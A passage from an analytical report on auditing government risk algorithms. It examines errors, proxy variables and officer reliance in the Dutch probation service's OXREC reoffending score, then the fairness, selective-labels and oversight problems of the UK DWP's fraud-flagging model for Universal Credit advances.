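Human review had not exposed the swap in seven years. An officer who sees a score of 35% cannot know that it should be 40%, and the officers could not see the parameters. A review of policy documents and journal articles would also have missed the error, because the published formulas were correct. A programmer could have caught it by calculating the scores of one prisoner and one non-prisoner by hand and comparing them with the software's output. The inspectors found that the service lacked adequate software tests.

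### Swedish data and missing variables

Even without programming errors, OXREC was a poor fit for the people the service used it on. The original data covered Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009, but Dutch officers use the score for prisoners, people with other sentences and unconvicted suspects.

Before the launch, the service asked the developers to test OXREC on data from 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The predictions were far too high on average, so the developers multiplied them all by a constant factor. OXREC was also worse at telling reoffenders from other people than it had been in Sweden, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.68 compared with 0.75. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Multiplying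 every score by the same factor cannot improve the AUC, because everyone stays in the same order.

Seena Fazel, who led OXREC's development, told NL Times (2026) that it was wrong to say the algorithm "relies" on older Swedish data. He said his team had adapted the model for the Dutch prison and probation population and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. Dutch data do set the average level of risk, but Swedish data still determine how much each characteristic counts, which was the Inspectorate's main objection.

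The characteristics themselves had changed too. The Swedish researchers counted people as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children. The definitions differ for eleven of the thirteen variables. The Dutch version also leaves out two variables from the original:

- **Migration background:** The service dropped this variable to avoid direct discrimination. The software gives everyone 30.75% of the parameter, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background.
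- **Severe mental illness, such as psychosis:** The developers had no Dutch data on this, so the software assumes that nobody has such an illness.

These substitutions can work when researchers study the average risk of a group, but they distort individual scores. A person with psychosis gets a score that is too low by the model's own standards, and the officer cannot enter the diagnosis. The Inspectorate explained that the parameters depend on one another, so removing a variable properly requires re-estimating all the others.

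The developers calculated the AUC of 0.68 before the service put its software into use, so it does not measure the scores that officers saw. Those scores came from swapped formulas, which can change how prisoners and non-prisoners are ranked.

### What the 21% measures

To estimate the effect of the errors and the two missing variables, the inspectors created an artificial dataset with every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. They calculated each score twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did, and compared the resulting risk categories.

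| | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Software's category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Software's category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

General reoffending scores that were too low were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and those that were too high by 6.2. Some errors exceeded 15 points. Errors for violent reoffending averaged about one point, because its formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ less. All 97 published judgments that mention OXREC refer to general reoffending, for which the errors were larger.

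The software chose a different category for 21% of the possible combinations of answers, which may not be 21% of people. Appendix B, which explains the simulation, does not mention weighting the combinations by how often they occur, so each one apparently counted once. A married woman of 80 with a high income and a violent past would then influence the result as much as a young, single, unemployed man, though probation officers see far more people like him.

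The weighting could even affect whether the wrong scores were mostly too low or too high. The form distinguishes four lengths of imprisonment, three of which are six months or more. The swap lowered the scores of prisoners in those three groups. If all four lengths had equal weight, these prisoners made up three quarters of the simulated cases, which may be why 75% of the simulated scores for general reoffending were too low.

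As a simplified example, suppose the software puts 19% of longer-term prisoners in too low a category and 27% of everyone else in too high a category, and makes no other mistakes. In a dataset with 75% longer-term prisoners, about 14% of categories would be too low and 7% too high, which is close to the Inspectorate's result. If only 20% of the service's real clients were longer-term prisoners, about 4% would be too low and 22% too high. An auditor could find out which error is more common among real clients by running both the faulty and the corrected calculations on the answers that officers have entered since 2018. This would show the effect of the programming errors, but not of the missing field for severe mental illness.

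The press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), put the figure less carefully, at "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The simplest explanation is that someone rounded 21% up. The quarter may instead be the share of cases in which at least one of the two categories was wrong. That share must be between 21% and 27%, depending on how often both were wrong together, but the full report does not give it. In either case, "recommendations" is the wrong word, because officers write those and the Inspectorate did not study how the scores had affected them. In the parliamentary questions *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), Struijs, a member of parliament, asked about the quarter, and Van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, answered with 21% and 6%.

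The simulation measured how far the software departed from the intended calculation, using no real people and no data on reoffending. NL Times wrote about "flawed predictions", which wrongly suggests that the inspectors had compared OXREC's scores with what people later did. The intended calculation can be wrong too. For example, the developers' formula might give 100 people a 52% chance of reoffending while the service's software gives them 48%. The software would have put all of them in the wrong category by the Inspectorate's standard, but its prediction would be more accurate than the formula's if 47 of them reoffended.

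The intended calculation, used here as the standard, apparently included migration background, which the service had left out for legal reasons. Some of the 21% may therefore reflect a deliberate omission that the service could not lawfully have reversed.

To find out how often OXREC was wrong about people, an auditor would have to take scores at least two years old, look up who reoffended and check whether the predicted rates matched the actual ones. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a high score may lead to treatment or prison, which can prevent new offences.

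### Neighbourhood and income as proxies

The service removed migration background from OXREC but kept the neighbourhood score and income. Either can act as a proxy variable, meaning a recorded feature that partly indicates an unrecorded one. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The service replied that OXREC did not include a question about ethnicity. Dekker (2020), then the minister responsible, told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status, not by ethnicity. Neither reply answered the objection, because a variable that measures poverty can also indicate ethnicity.

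The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers both variables likely proxies for race or nationality. It accepts them only if an agency shows that they substantially improve the predictions, that it has no reasonable alternative, and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The probation service had never compared OXREC with and without the two variables, so the Inspectorate concluded that the current use of OXREC was unlawful.

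The service had argued that the neighbourhood score hardly mattered, because it changed the probabilities by 0 to 2% on average. An effect this small limits the harm, although it can still move someone across a threshold. It also makes the score harder to justify, because including it is unlikely to improve the predictions substantially.

The inspectors found that the service used suspect variables without the required justification. They did not compare false positive rates, calibration or average scores for people with and without a migration background, so it remains unknown whether OXREC's scores were wrong more often for people with a migration background than for others.

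Removing the two variables might not solve the problem, and retraining the model might make it worse. The developers estimated the neighbourhood parameter with migration background also in the model, so it mostly leaves out what migration background already explained. Re-estimating the parameters without migration background, as the Inspectorate's advice on omitted variables implies, could shift part of its effect onto neighbourhood and income, making them stronger proxies. An auditor would notice this only by comparing outcomes between groups before and after retraining.

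The government has not decided what to do about the variables. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), State Secretary Van Bruggen agreed that ignoring characteristics associated with reoffending could make the estimates less realistic, and said that the service would remove variables only if they led to unjustified distinctions between people.

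### How officers used the score

The service's main defence is that a person always makes the final assessment. Officers form their own judgement and then use OXREC as a "mirror" to check it. The service says officers rarely learn whether their clients reoffend, so they get little feedback on their predictions. A score based on similar people can correct a gut feeling, and the service cites research in which professionals and algorithms together did better than professionals alone. The Algoritmeregister, the government's public algorithm register, lists OXREC as one component of a structured professional judgement.

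Officers learned in training that OXREC supplements their judgement and that they can depart from it if they give reasons, but the inspectors found that the training also partly undermined this approach. In a training podcast, officers heard that their own judgement was as reliable as a coin toss. In another passage, a speaker discussed a case that OXREC rated as low risk and the officer as medium, and suggested that the officer could check whether the score was only a point or two below medium and adjust the professional judgement accordingly. Nobody told the officers that OXREC's AUC of 0.68 was closer to a coin toss than to perfect prediction, and the training did not explain the algorithm well enough for them to recognise when it was less reliable.

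The order of the screens may also have influenced officers. They filled in OXREC after collecting all their information. The software then displayed the result, copied it into the report and immediately asked for the final judgement. The Inspectorate saw a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number people see. Anchoring differs from automation bias because it can occur even when people don't particularly trust the number, so telling officers to be sceptical may not prevent it.

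The inspectors interviewed five officers about their use of OXREC. The officers said it counted as much as their own estimate, saved them some thinking and explaining, and sometimes decided doubtful cases. Some also said they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score. Five interviews show that some officers let OXREC settle doubtful cases, but not how many across the service do.

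### Why 78% agreement proves little

According to the service's records for the whole caseload, officers' final judgements matched OXREC in 78% of cases and overrode it in the other 22%. For the three sexual offence scores, the agreement rate was 82.1%. These figures don't show whether officers copy the algorithm or think for themselves.

Some agreement happens by chance. Suppose an officer and an algorithm each rate 50% of people as low risk, 30% as medium and 20% as high, but assign these ratings at random and independently of each other. Both ratings will be low in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases, medium in 9% and high in 4%, so they will agree in 38% of cases.

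Officers and OXREC also use much of the same evidence, including a person's criminal record, work, finances and addictions. Suppose the evidence in 65% of cases is so clear that any competent assessor would choose the same category, and that in the rest the officer and the algorithm agree only by chance, which happens 38% of the time. They would then agree in 78% of cases (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.38), even if officers never looked at the score.

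The same 78% could come from officers who depend heavily on OXREC. If their own judgement matched the score only by chance, they would initially agree with it in 38% of cases. If they then adopted the score's category in 65% of the remaining cases, agreement would rise to 78%. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show whether officers ignore the score or defer to it in most cases where their own judgement differs.

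A 2021 study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OXREC score and the person's criminal history had the strongest relationship with the officer's final judgement. For violent reoffending, OXREC was the strongest factor, but the study concluded that it was not decisive. Like the agreement rate, these relationships do not show how much officers relied on the score, because a thorough officer and a sound algorithm would reach similar conclusions about the same facts.

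The 22% of cases in which officers disagreed with OXREC are just as hard to interpret. Officers may have noticed a psychosis that OXREC does not take into account, or they may have let prejudice override a sound estimate. Only data on who reoffended could show which.

### Recording the judgement before and after

A small change to the software would provide much better evidence. The officer would fill in the OXREC questions as usual, but the software would hide the result until the officer had recorded a category. It would then display the score and ask for a final judgement. An auditor could count how often the two judgements differ and whether the changes are towards the score. In this invented example, two offices have the same final agreement rate:

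| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First judgement matches the score | 760 | 380 |
| First judgement differs from the score | 240 | 620 |
| Officer then switches to the score's category | 20 | 400 |
| Final judgement matches the score | 780 | 780 |
| Differences that end in a switch | 8% | 65% |

Officers in office A keep their own view in most disagreements, while officers in office B usually give it up. Recording officers' judgements before they see the score would also test the service's defence that the score acts as a mirror. It can do so only if the officer has already formed a judgement, and a system that records only one judgement, after displaying the score, can't show whether the officer had.

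Officers may be right to switch often, since the score may be correct. After two years, the auditor could check how many of the people whom officers had moved from medium to low had reoffended. If fewer than 30% had, the change was justified on average. If 40% had, the officers should have kept their first judgement. Office B would have enough switches for a useful comparison, but office A would need many years to collect enough.

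The test has some weaknesses. An officer who has recorded a judgement may be reluctant to change it, so the score might have less influence during the test than in ordinary work. Another officer may put little effort into the first judgement because the score is about to appear. After seven years with OXREC, many officers can also probably guess the score, so their first judgement is not fully independent of it. People also sometimes change their minds because someone asks them twice. To separate that effect from the score's, an auditor would need a randomised test with a comparison group that reconsiders without seeing a score.

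### The response to the report

The Inspectorate told the probation service and the ministry about its first findings in the summer of 2025. It advised the service to correct the programming errors as soon as possible or suspend OXREC until it had done so. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OXREC until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have completed about 25,000 assessments in the meantime. Van Bruggen told parliament that the service needed the time to prepare new working arrangements and could not responsibly have paused sooner.

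During the pause, officers assess people without the score, and colleagues check their work. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the plan is to bring OXREC back after the service has verified the whole implementation and investigated possible discrimination. The service has also commissioned the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires, which it had never carried out for OXREC. The government expected to report progress to parliament in autumn 2026.

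The ministry regretted the errors but said that nobody could establish afterwards whether they had led to different advice, let alone different sentences, because an officer's judgement cannot be reconstructed. Van Bruggen also said that the government knew of no one who had demonstrably received a heavier punishment because of the algorithm. That is weak reassurance if nobody can reconstruct the cases. The possible harm is serious because probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial, as Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) acknowledges.

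The ministry is right about individual cases, but an auditor could still estimate an average effect from old records. People with scores of 29% and 31% have almost the same predicted risk, yet OXREC labels the first group low and the second medium. If officers' own ratings, or the conditions they recommended, changed abruptly at 30%, the label probably caused the change. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, would measure the label's effect only for people close to the threshold, but small errors are also most likely to put these people in the wrong category.

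### Whether OXREC counts as AI

The service and the Inspectorate also disagreed about whether the EU's AI Act applies to OXREC. The service said that OXREC is not an AI system because it does not keep learning while in use. The Inspectorate replied that under the Act an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. It considered OXREC an AI system because OXREC infers how to produce its output. The developers had used the data on Swedish prisoners to estimate how people's characteristics relate to reoffending. The Inspectorate did not regard the three sexual offence scores as AI, because people had devised their scoring rules.

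In July 2026, four Dutch academics examined the dispute in a law journal article, *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026). They agreed that a system need not keep learning to count as AI. They found the Inspectorate's other argument plausible but less certain than the Inspectorate had suggested. In Cox regression, researchers choose the variables and how they combine, and the algorithm only estimates their weights. A neural network can find combinations itself, for example that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. But some simple spam filters also only estimate weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists generally call those machine learning.

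The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad definition of AI, but they are not binding. Bijlsma and colleagues warned that the Act could cover ordinary statistics in education, finance and medicine if the definition is broad, but might miss scores that affect people's liberty, which it was partly meant to regulate, if the definition is narrow. They were also unconvinced by the Inspectorate's distinction between OXREC and the sexual offence scores, since all four are based on statistical research. The EU's Court of Justice will eventually have to decide how to interpret the definition.

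If the service is right that OXREC is not an AI system, an audit office that chooses its audits from a list of AI systems could miss it, just as it could miss the rent allowance rules. If the Inspectorate is right, OXREC is a high-risk AI system and the service has until August 2030 to meet most of the requirements. The rules on data protection and discrimination apply in either case.

The AI Act bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The Inspectorate concluded that the ban does not cover OXREC because an officer also assesses the person. That conclusion would be much harder to defend if a before-and-after test found that officers nearly always gave up their own judgement when it differed from the score.

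## Fraud flags on Universal Credit advances in the United Kingdom

The Dutch inspectors could show that OXREC's software departed from the intended formula, but not how often its predictions about people were wrong. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has better evidence about a model that flags possible fraud in requests for benefit advances. Officials decide every flagged request, so DWP can count how many flags they confirm, and it has published comparisons between groups of claimants. It knows much less about unflagged requests, which it normally pays automatically.

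### From request to decision

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age who are unemployed or on low incomes. The first payment can take up to six weeks. New claimants who need money sooner can ask for an advance, which they repay out of later payments. In the financial year 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

Applicants once had to attend a meeting where staff verified their circumstances. According to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the first 18 months of online applications produced about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests, worth £98 million to £147 million. DWP responded with several new controls, including a machine learning model that went into service in May 2022. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) sets out what happens to a request:

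1. The model receives data from the claim and calculates the probability that the request is fraudulent. It learned to do this from the outcomes of past requests.
2. If the probability is above a threshold, the software pauses the payment and refers the request to an official.
3. The official reviews the evidence, sometimes after asking the claimant for more, and approves or refuses the advance.
4. DWP feeds the official's decision back into the model to improve it.

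A claimant who is refused an advance can ask again, and officials decide separately whether the person can have Universal Credit itself. The model uses the claimant's age because age can affect the size of the advance. Age is the only input that is a protected characteristic under the Equality Act 2010, which restricts discrimination based on nine traits, including race, sex and disability.

The reported savings are small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, wrote that officials had refused about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, which saved less than £5 million. DWP has no estimate of what the model cost.

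### Which groups the model flags

In July 2025, DWP published *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the model for 2024–25. It compares groups of claimants on two measures. "Risking disparity" is the difference between groups in the share of requests that the model flags. "Outcome disparity" is the difference in the share of those flags that officials confirm by refusing the advance. That second share is the model's precision if the officials are always right.

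DWP published both as relative likelihoods, meaning one group's rate divided by a comparison group's rate. If the model flagged 2% of requests from UK nationals and 4.54% of requests from other people, the relative likelihood would be 2.27. DWP did not publish the underlying percentages. It calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of a flag | Relative likelihood that officials confirm a flag |
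|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. The figure of 49.24 may be unreliable because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data.

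DWP considers a result good if the flag rate and the rate at which officials confirm flags move in the same direction. The model flags people under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and officials confirm a larger share of those flags. It also flags people aged 45 and over more often, but officials confirm a smaller share of their flags. Non-UK nationals get more than twice as many flags as UK nationals, with no higher confirmation rate. DWP concluded that the model was working less well than expected for these groups and decided to retrain it. It kept the model in use and described its concerns about discrimination as minimal.

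Checking only the direction of the two measures is a weak test. Couples passed because both their ratios are below 1, even though officials confirm flags on couples only about a quarter as often as flags on single claimants. If 20% of flags on single claimants were correct, fewer than 5% of flags on couples would be. A ratio of 0.86 for people aged 45 to 54 counted as a reason to retrain the model, so the couples' result deserved at least as much attention.

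The published ratios also imply that non-UK nationals are at least 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to have the model flag their request and an official then clear it. The model flags them 2.27 times as often, and officials confirm a slightly smaller share of those flags. For people aged 55 to 65, the corresponding ratio is at least 2.80.

Claimants whom the model flagged and an official approved had a median delay of one day, while requests without a referral were typically paid the same day. Up to half of these approved claimants could have waited longer than a day, and the median does not show how long the slowest cases took. The National Audit Office also pointed out that a referral can require claimants to find extra evidence, a burden that falls disproportionately on groups that are referred too often.

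DWP officials explained the disparities to the Public Accounts Committee at a hearing in December 2025, recorded in *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025). Neil Couling, the director general responsible for fraud, said that pensioners can usually claim Universal Credit only if their partner is below pension age, so the system treats them as unusual. Sarah Olney, a committee member, objected that the disparity began at 45. Couling replied that pensioners can have much younger partners.

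That may explain the result for people over 66, but it fits the other age groups poorly. If couples with one pensioner caused most of the extra flags, couples as a whole would probably get more flags than single claimants, but they get fewer. DWP could test this explanation by publishing age results for single claimants alone. On non-UK nationals, Couling said that some people from abroad can claim Universal Credit and others cannot, and that the model flagged too many of those who can.

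### The fraud that nobody looks for

Suppose DWP receives 100,000 requests and the model flags 2,000 of them. Officials refuse 116 of these as fraudulent and clear the rest. If none of the other 98,000 requests is fraudulent, the model has flagged every fraudulent request, but if 1,884 of them are, it has missed 94% of the fraudulent requests. The records of the 2,000 referrals would be the same in both cases.

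DWP learns whether a request was fraudulent only if someone checks it, and the model largely determines which requests officials check. This is known as the selective labels problem. DWP can therefore use referrals to measure the precision of the flags but not the false negative rate. The problem also affects retraining. If the model never flags a new kind of fraud and no other control detects it, DWP will record those requests as honest and train the next version of the model to treat them as safe.

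An auditor can solve this by having officials also check requests chosen at random, whatever their scores. Suppose officials check 1,000 random requests and find 20 frauds, or 2%. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 1.1% to 2.9%. Among 100,000 requests, that means 1,100 to 2,900 frauds. The 116 that the model caught would be between 4% and 11% of the total, so its false negative rate would be between 89% and 96%. Although this range is wide, it would be enough to show that the model misses most fraud.

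The same sample gives very imprecise estimates for small groups. If it includes 100 people aged 55 to 65 and officials find two frauds among them, the confidence interval for that group's fraud rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a fraud rate of 2% in one group from 4% in another, an auditor would need about 1,100 checked requests from each. If one group makes up a tenth of all claimants, a simple random sample would need about 11,000 people to include enough of them. Drawing a separate random sample from each group would require far fewer checks.

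DWP already has a control group, which combines random samples of requests that the model rated as low risk and high risk "in equal proportions". DWP sends officials the low-risk sample partly to monitor false negatives. Officials confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among the model's flags as in the control group.

The description does not say whether DWP weighted the results or sampled the same percentage of low-risk and high-risk requests, but DWP must have done one or the other to get a ratio of 2.9. If half the combined sample had been flagged requests and DWP had simply counted the frauds, the sample's fraud rate would have been at least half the rate among flagged requests, so the ratio could not have exceeded 2. With either method, 2.9 would be the ratio of the fraud rate among flagged requests to the rate among all requests.

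An auditor could then calculate the false negative rate from the share of requests that the model flags. The share of all fraud that the model catches is 2.9 times that share. If it flags 2% of requests, as in the example, it catches 5.8% of the fraud. DWP withholds the number of requests that the model handles and has not published the share it flags.

The ratio also gives a rough idea of the model's precision. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, which is at most 7.5% of the money paid. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of flags would be correct and the rest would fall on honest people. The true fraud rate among requests could be somewhat higher, since the estimate leaves out fraud that officials stopped before payment.

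The range from zero to £60 million is so wide because DWP infers it from broader fraud statistics. Schofield told the committee that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances. It does have one for Universal Credit as a whole. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) cites that programme's estimate that fraud accounted for 6.8% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, down from 8.0% the year before. The control group for the advances model could provide a similar estimate if it is large enough and officials check it thoroughly.

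*Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examines 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud detection systems and reports that DWP refused to release the error rate of the advances model. DWP argued that such details could help fraudsters. That is a good reason to keep the model's inputs and threshold secret, but a much less convincing reason to withhold its false negative rate, which would not tell a fraudster how to avoid a flag.

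### What a confirmation rate can hide

DWP counts a flag as correct if an official refuses the advance, but officials can be wrong, and may be wrong more often about some groups. Suppose they review 1,000 flagged requests from UK nationals, 100 of them fraudulent, and 1,000 from non-UK nationals, 50 of them fraudulent. They refuse all the fraudulent requests, but also refuse 47 honest non-UK nationals who cannot produce a foreign document in time. The confirmation rates are 10% and 9.7%, so the relative likelihood is 0.97, the same as in DWP's results. In this example, though, flags on non-UK nationals are only half as likely to be correct. DWP's figures cannot rule out such errors, and if they happened, the model would learn from them.

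How much fraud officials find, and therefore the confirmation rate, depends on how thoroughly they check as well as on the claimants. Couling told the committee that staff who reviewed claims from the pandemic had found surprisingly little fraud. When he asked DWP's analysts why, they said that the checks for the official statistics were much more detailed. In 2024–25, a separate review programme that targeted risky Universal Credit claims found errors in 20% of them, while the random checks for the official statistics found errors in 24%, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the random checks counted errors as small as 10p.

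An auditor could ask experienced investigators to re-examine a random selection of refused and approved requests without telling them the first decision. Since a refused advance does not end the claim for Universal Credit, the auditor could also use DWP's later records to count how many people who were refused an advance went on to prove their identity and receive the benefit. Some of these refusals may have been justified, but if the share of refused people who later received the benefit was much higher in one group, that would suggest that officials had wrongly refused its members.

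Even if officials judged every flag correctly, confirmation rates could differ between groups because risk is spread differently within them. For example, a model might score everyone accurately and flag anyone with at least a 10% risk of fraud. If half the people it flags in group A have a 12% risk and the other half have a 48% risk, officials will confirm 30% of those flags. If everyone it flags in group B has a 15% risk, they will confirm 15%. The flags would be right twice as often in group A, although the model applied the same standard to both groups. The low confirmation rates for older claimants therefore do not prove that the model overstates their risk.

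Equal confirmation rates can be misleading as well. Suppose the model exaggerates the risk for some people in group B and flags them when their real risk is only 6%. If half the flagged people in group B have a 6% risk and the other half 54%, officials will again confirm 30% of the flags. The model would seem to treat the two groups equally, even though people in group A with a 6% risk get their money without a check.

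A better test would use only requests with scores just above the threshold. If officials confirm the flags on 12% of these requests from UK nationals and 6% of those from non-UK nationals, the model probably overstates the risk for non-UK nationals. The auditor could also use the control group to check calibration for UK and non-UK nationals, including those the model did not flag. Both tests need individual scores, which DWP has, and many cases.

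### Officials who don't know why they have a case

DWP guards against bias among officials in two ways. It mixes control cases into the referrals, and it does not show officials a risk score or tell them that a referral came from the model. These safeguards address a weakness of the Dutch probation system, in which officers saw the OXREC score before recording their own judgement. DWP officials cannot copy a score they do not see, so their refusal of a request is better evidence of a problem with it than a probation officer's agreement with OXREC was of a high risk.

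The official does know that the request was referred, which may be enough to create suspicion. Control cases should reduce that suspicion by making a referral a less reliable sign of fraud. They are a random sample of low-risk requests, a few of which may be fraudulent, although Couling described them to the committee as "false positives".

Hiding the score also has a drawback. The model may have flagged a request because of a pattern that is visible only across many requests. Without a hint of what to look for, an official might approve a fraudulent request, and DWP would then count the flag as a mistake.

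The two safeguards would allow an auditor to measure several things about the officials:

- **Wrongful refusals:** Investigators could re-examine 500 control cases in depth. If 490 are honest and officials refused 15 of those, the officials' false positive rate is about 3%. With more cases, the auditor could compare this rate between older and younger claimants, or between UK and non-UK nationals.
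- **Missed fraud:** Investigators could re-examine approved requests in the same way and count the frauds. These would usually be easier to find among the model's flags, where fraud is more common.
- **Whether the blinding works:** The auditor could ask officials to guess which referrals came from the model. If half the cases are controls and officials guess right about half the time, they probably cannot tell. If they are right 80% of the time, the age or nationality on the file may be giving the model's flags away.

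Measuring automation bias directly would require a randomised test in which only some officials saw the flag. Computer Weekly asked DWP whether it had assessed automation bias, but had received no reply when it published *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

The fairness assessment mentions the mixing and the blinding as safeguards and reports the ratio of 2.9, but it does not report how many control cases officials received, how many they refused or how often two officials agreed about the same file. DWP already has most of the data needed to publish the missing figures. The re-examinations would be the main extra work.

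### Why age was the only protected characteristic

Universal Credit claimants can answer optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have given an answer other than "prefer not to say". The response rate among claimants whom the model flagged was below this threshold. DWP had everyone's age because people give their date of birth when they claim. It therefore analysed only age out of the nine protected characteristics. It also analysed nationality, couple status and reported illness to understand the model better.

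A minimum response rate is useful because missing answers make the true share of disabled people uncertain. Suppose the model flags 1,000 people, 600 answer the question about disability, and 120 of them, or 20%, say they are disabled. If none of the other 400 are disabled, the true share is 12%, and if all of them are, it is 52%. A 70% response rate would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. If 140 of 700 people said they were disabled, the true share could still be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

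DWP could publish such ranges instead of nothing. It could also contact a random sample of people who did not answer. This would be easiest for those officials had cleared, who are mostly genuine claimants DWP can still reach. They are also the people an unfair model would harm. Other auditors have linked records or inferred ethnicity when they had no direct data.

DWP wrote that the Equality Act mentions nationality but does not protect it. This is doubtful, because section 9 of the Act defines race as including nationality. The higher flag rate for non-UK nationals is therefore relevant to race discrimination. The model could still be lawful if DWP showed that the indirect disadvantage is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud.

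An earlier analysis, from February 2024, had treated nationality as a protected characteristic, along with age, disability and marital status, and found statistically significant disparities for all four. DWP did not publish it, but released a redacted version after a freedom of information request. According to Computer Weekly, the redactions hid which age groups and nationalities the model flagged more often.

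### What outside scrutiny added

The National Audit Office reported the disparities more bluntly than DWP had, saying that the model over-referred older claimants and non-UK nationals. It also noted the missing cost estimate and the extra evidence that claimants had to provide. But it took its account of how the model works from DWP's documents and its disparity figures from DWP's own analysis. DWP said that it was reasonable and proportionate to continue using the model, and that it would keep improving it.

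The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for parliament, had asked for the 2024 results and received them in a private briefing in June 2025. At the December hearing, its chair asked how DWP could know that the model was good value without knowing its cost. Schofield answered that the model was a small part of DWP's work against fraud and an experiment that DWP would keep evaluating. DWP also committed to publishing future assessments at the committee's request.

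Couling told the committee that he had renamed them "effectiveness" assessments because critics had misunderstood the word "fairness". He argued that fraudsters pretend to belong to groups with protected characteristics, for example by falsely claiming to be disabled to get more money, so a good model will flag those groups more often. That can happen, but in DWP's own results, people who reported an illness were much less likely to be flagged. An effectiveness assessment also cannot replace a fairness assessment, because a model can find fraud efficiently while most of its false alarms fall on one group.

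The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in the United Kingdom after Brexit, looked into possible discrimination by nationality. It visited DWP and saw classified information. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (August 2026) reported that the IMA would take no further action. DWP had satisfied the IMA that the model did not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor, and the IMA concluded that EU citizens covered by the Brexit agreements were at no greater risk of disadvantage.

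The evidence that the IMA describes does not support such a broad conclusion. A model that does not use nationality can still use proxies for it, and DWP had found that non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to get a flag. The result for EU citizens might be better, but DWP's assessment does not report it separately. The IMA also relied on reports by other bodies, including the National Audit Office, whose account was based partly on DWP's documents. An auditor would need to compare flags, clearances and delays for EU and British citizens.

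Campaigners have questioned whether the model is worth its burden on claimants. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the model's small savings raised doubts about whether it was proportionate. The 7,000 refusals amount to about 2,300 a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. A DWP spokesperson replied that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk and that people always made the final decision. These points do not address the model's cost or the number of honest people it flags, on which Selman's objection depends. Amnesty International told the committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" because of the missing data. That claim is too strong for age and nationality, which DWP tested, but fair for ethnicity as long as DWP relies on the optional questions.

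DWP published an entry for the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in the government's collection of algorithm records in December 2025. The entry confirms the sequence from score to decision and says that claimants can appeal. DWP withheld 17 fields, including the amount of data and how often officials use the tool. The collection as a whole is also incomplete. The committee found that it had grown to 125 records by early 2026 but that only 11 mentioned fraud, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*.

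DWP sent the committee the next assessment of the model with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July 2026, which the committee published on 3 September. A fair test of the retraining would compare flag rates and confirmation rates before and after it, for the same groups and with the same definitions. Lower flag rates for older claimants and non-UK nationals would reduce the burden on them, but checking whether the retrained model also missed more fraud would require the control group.

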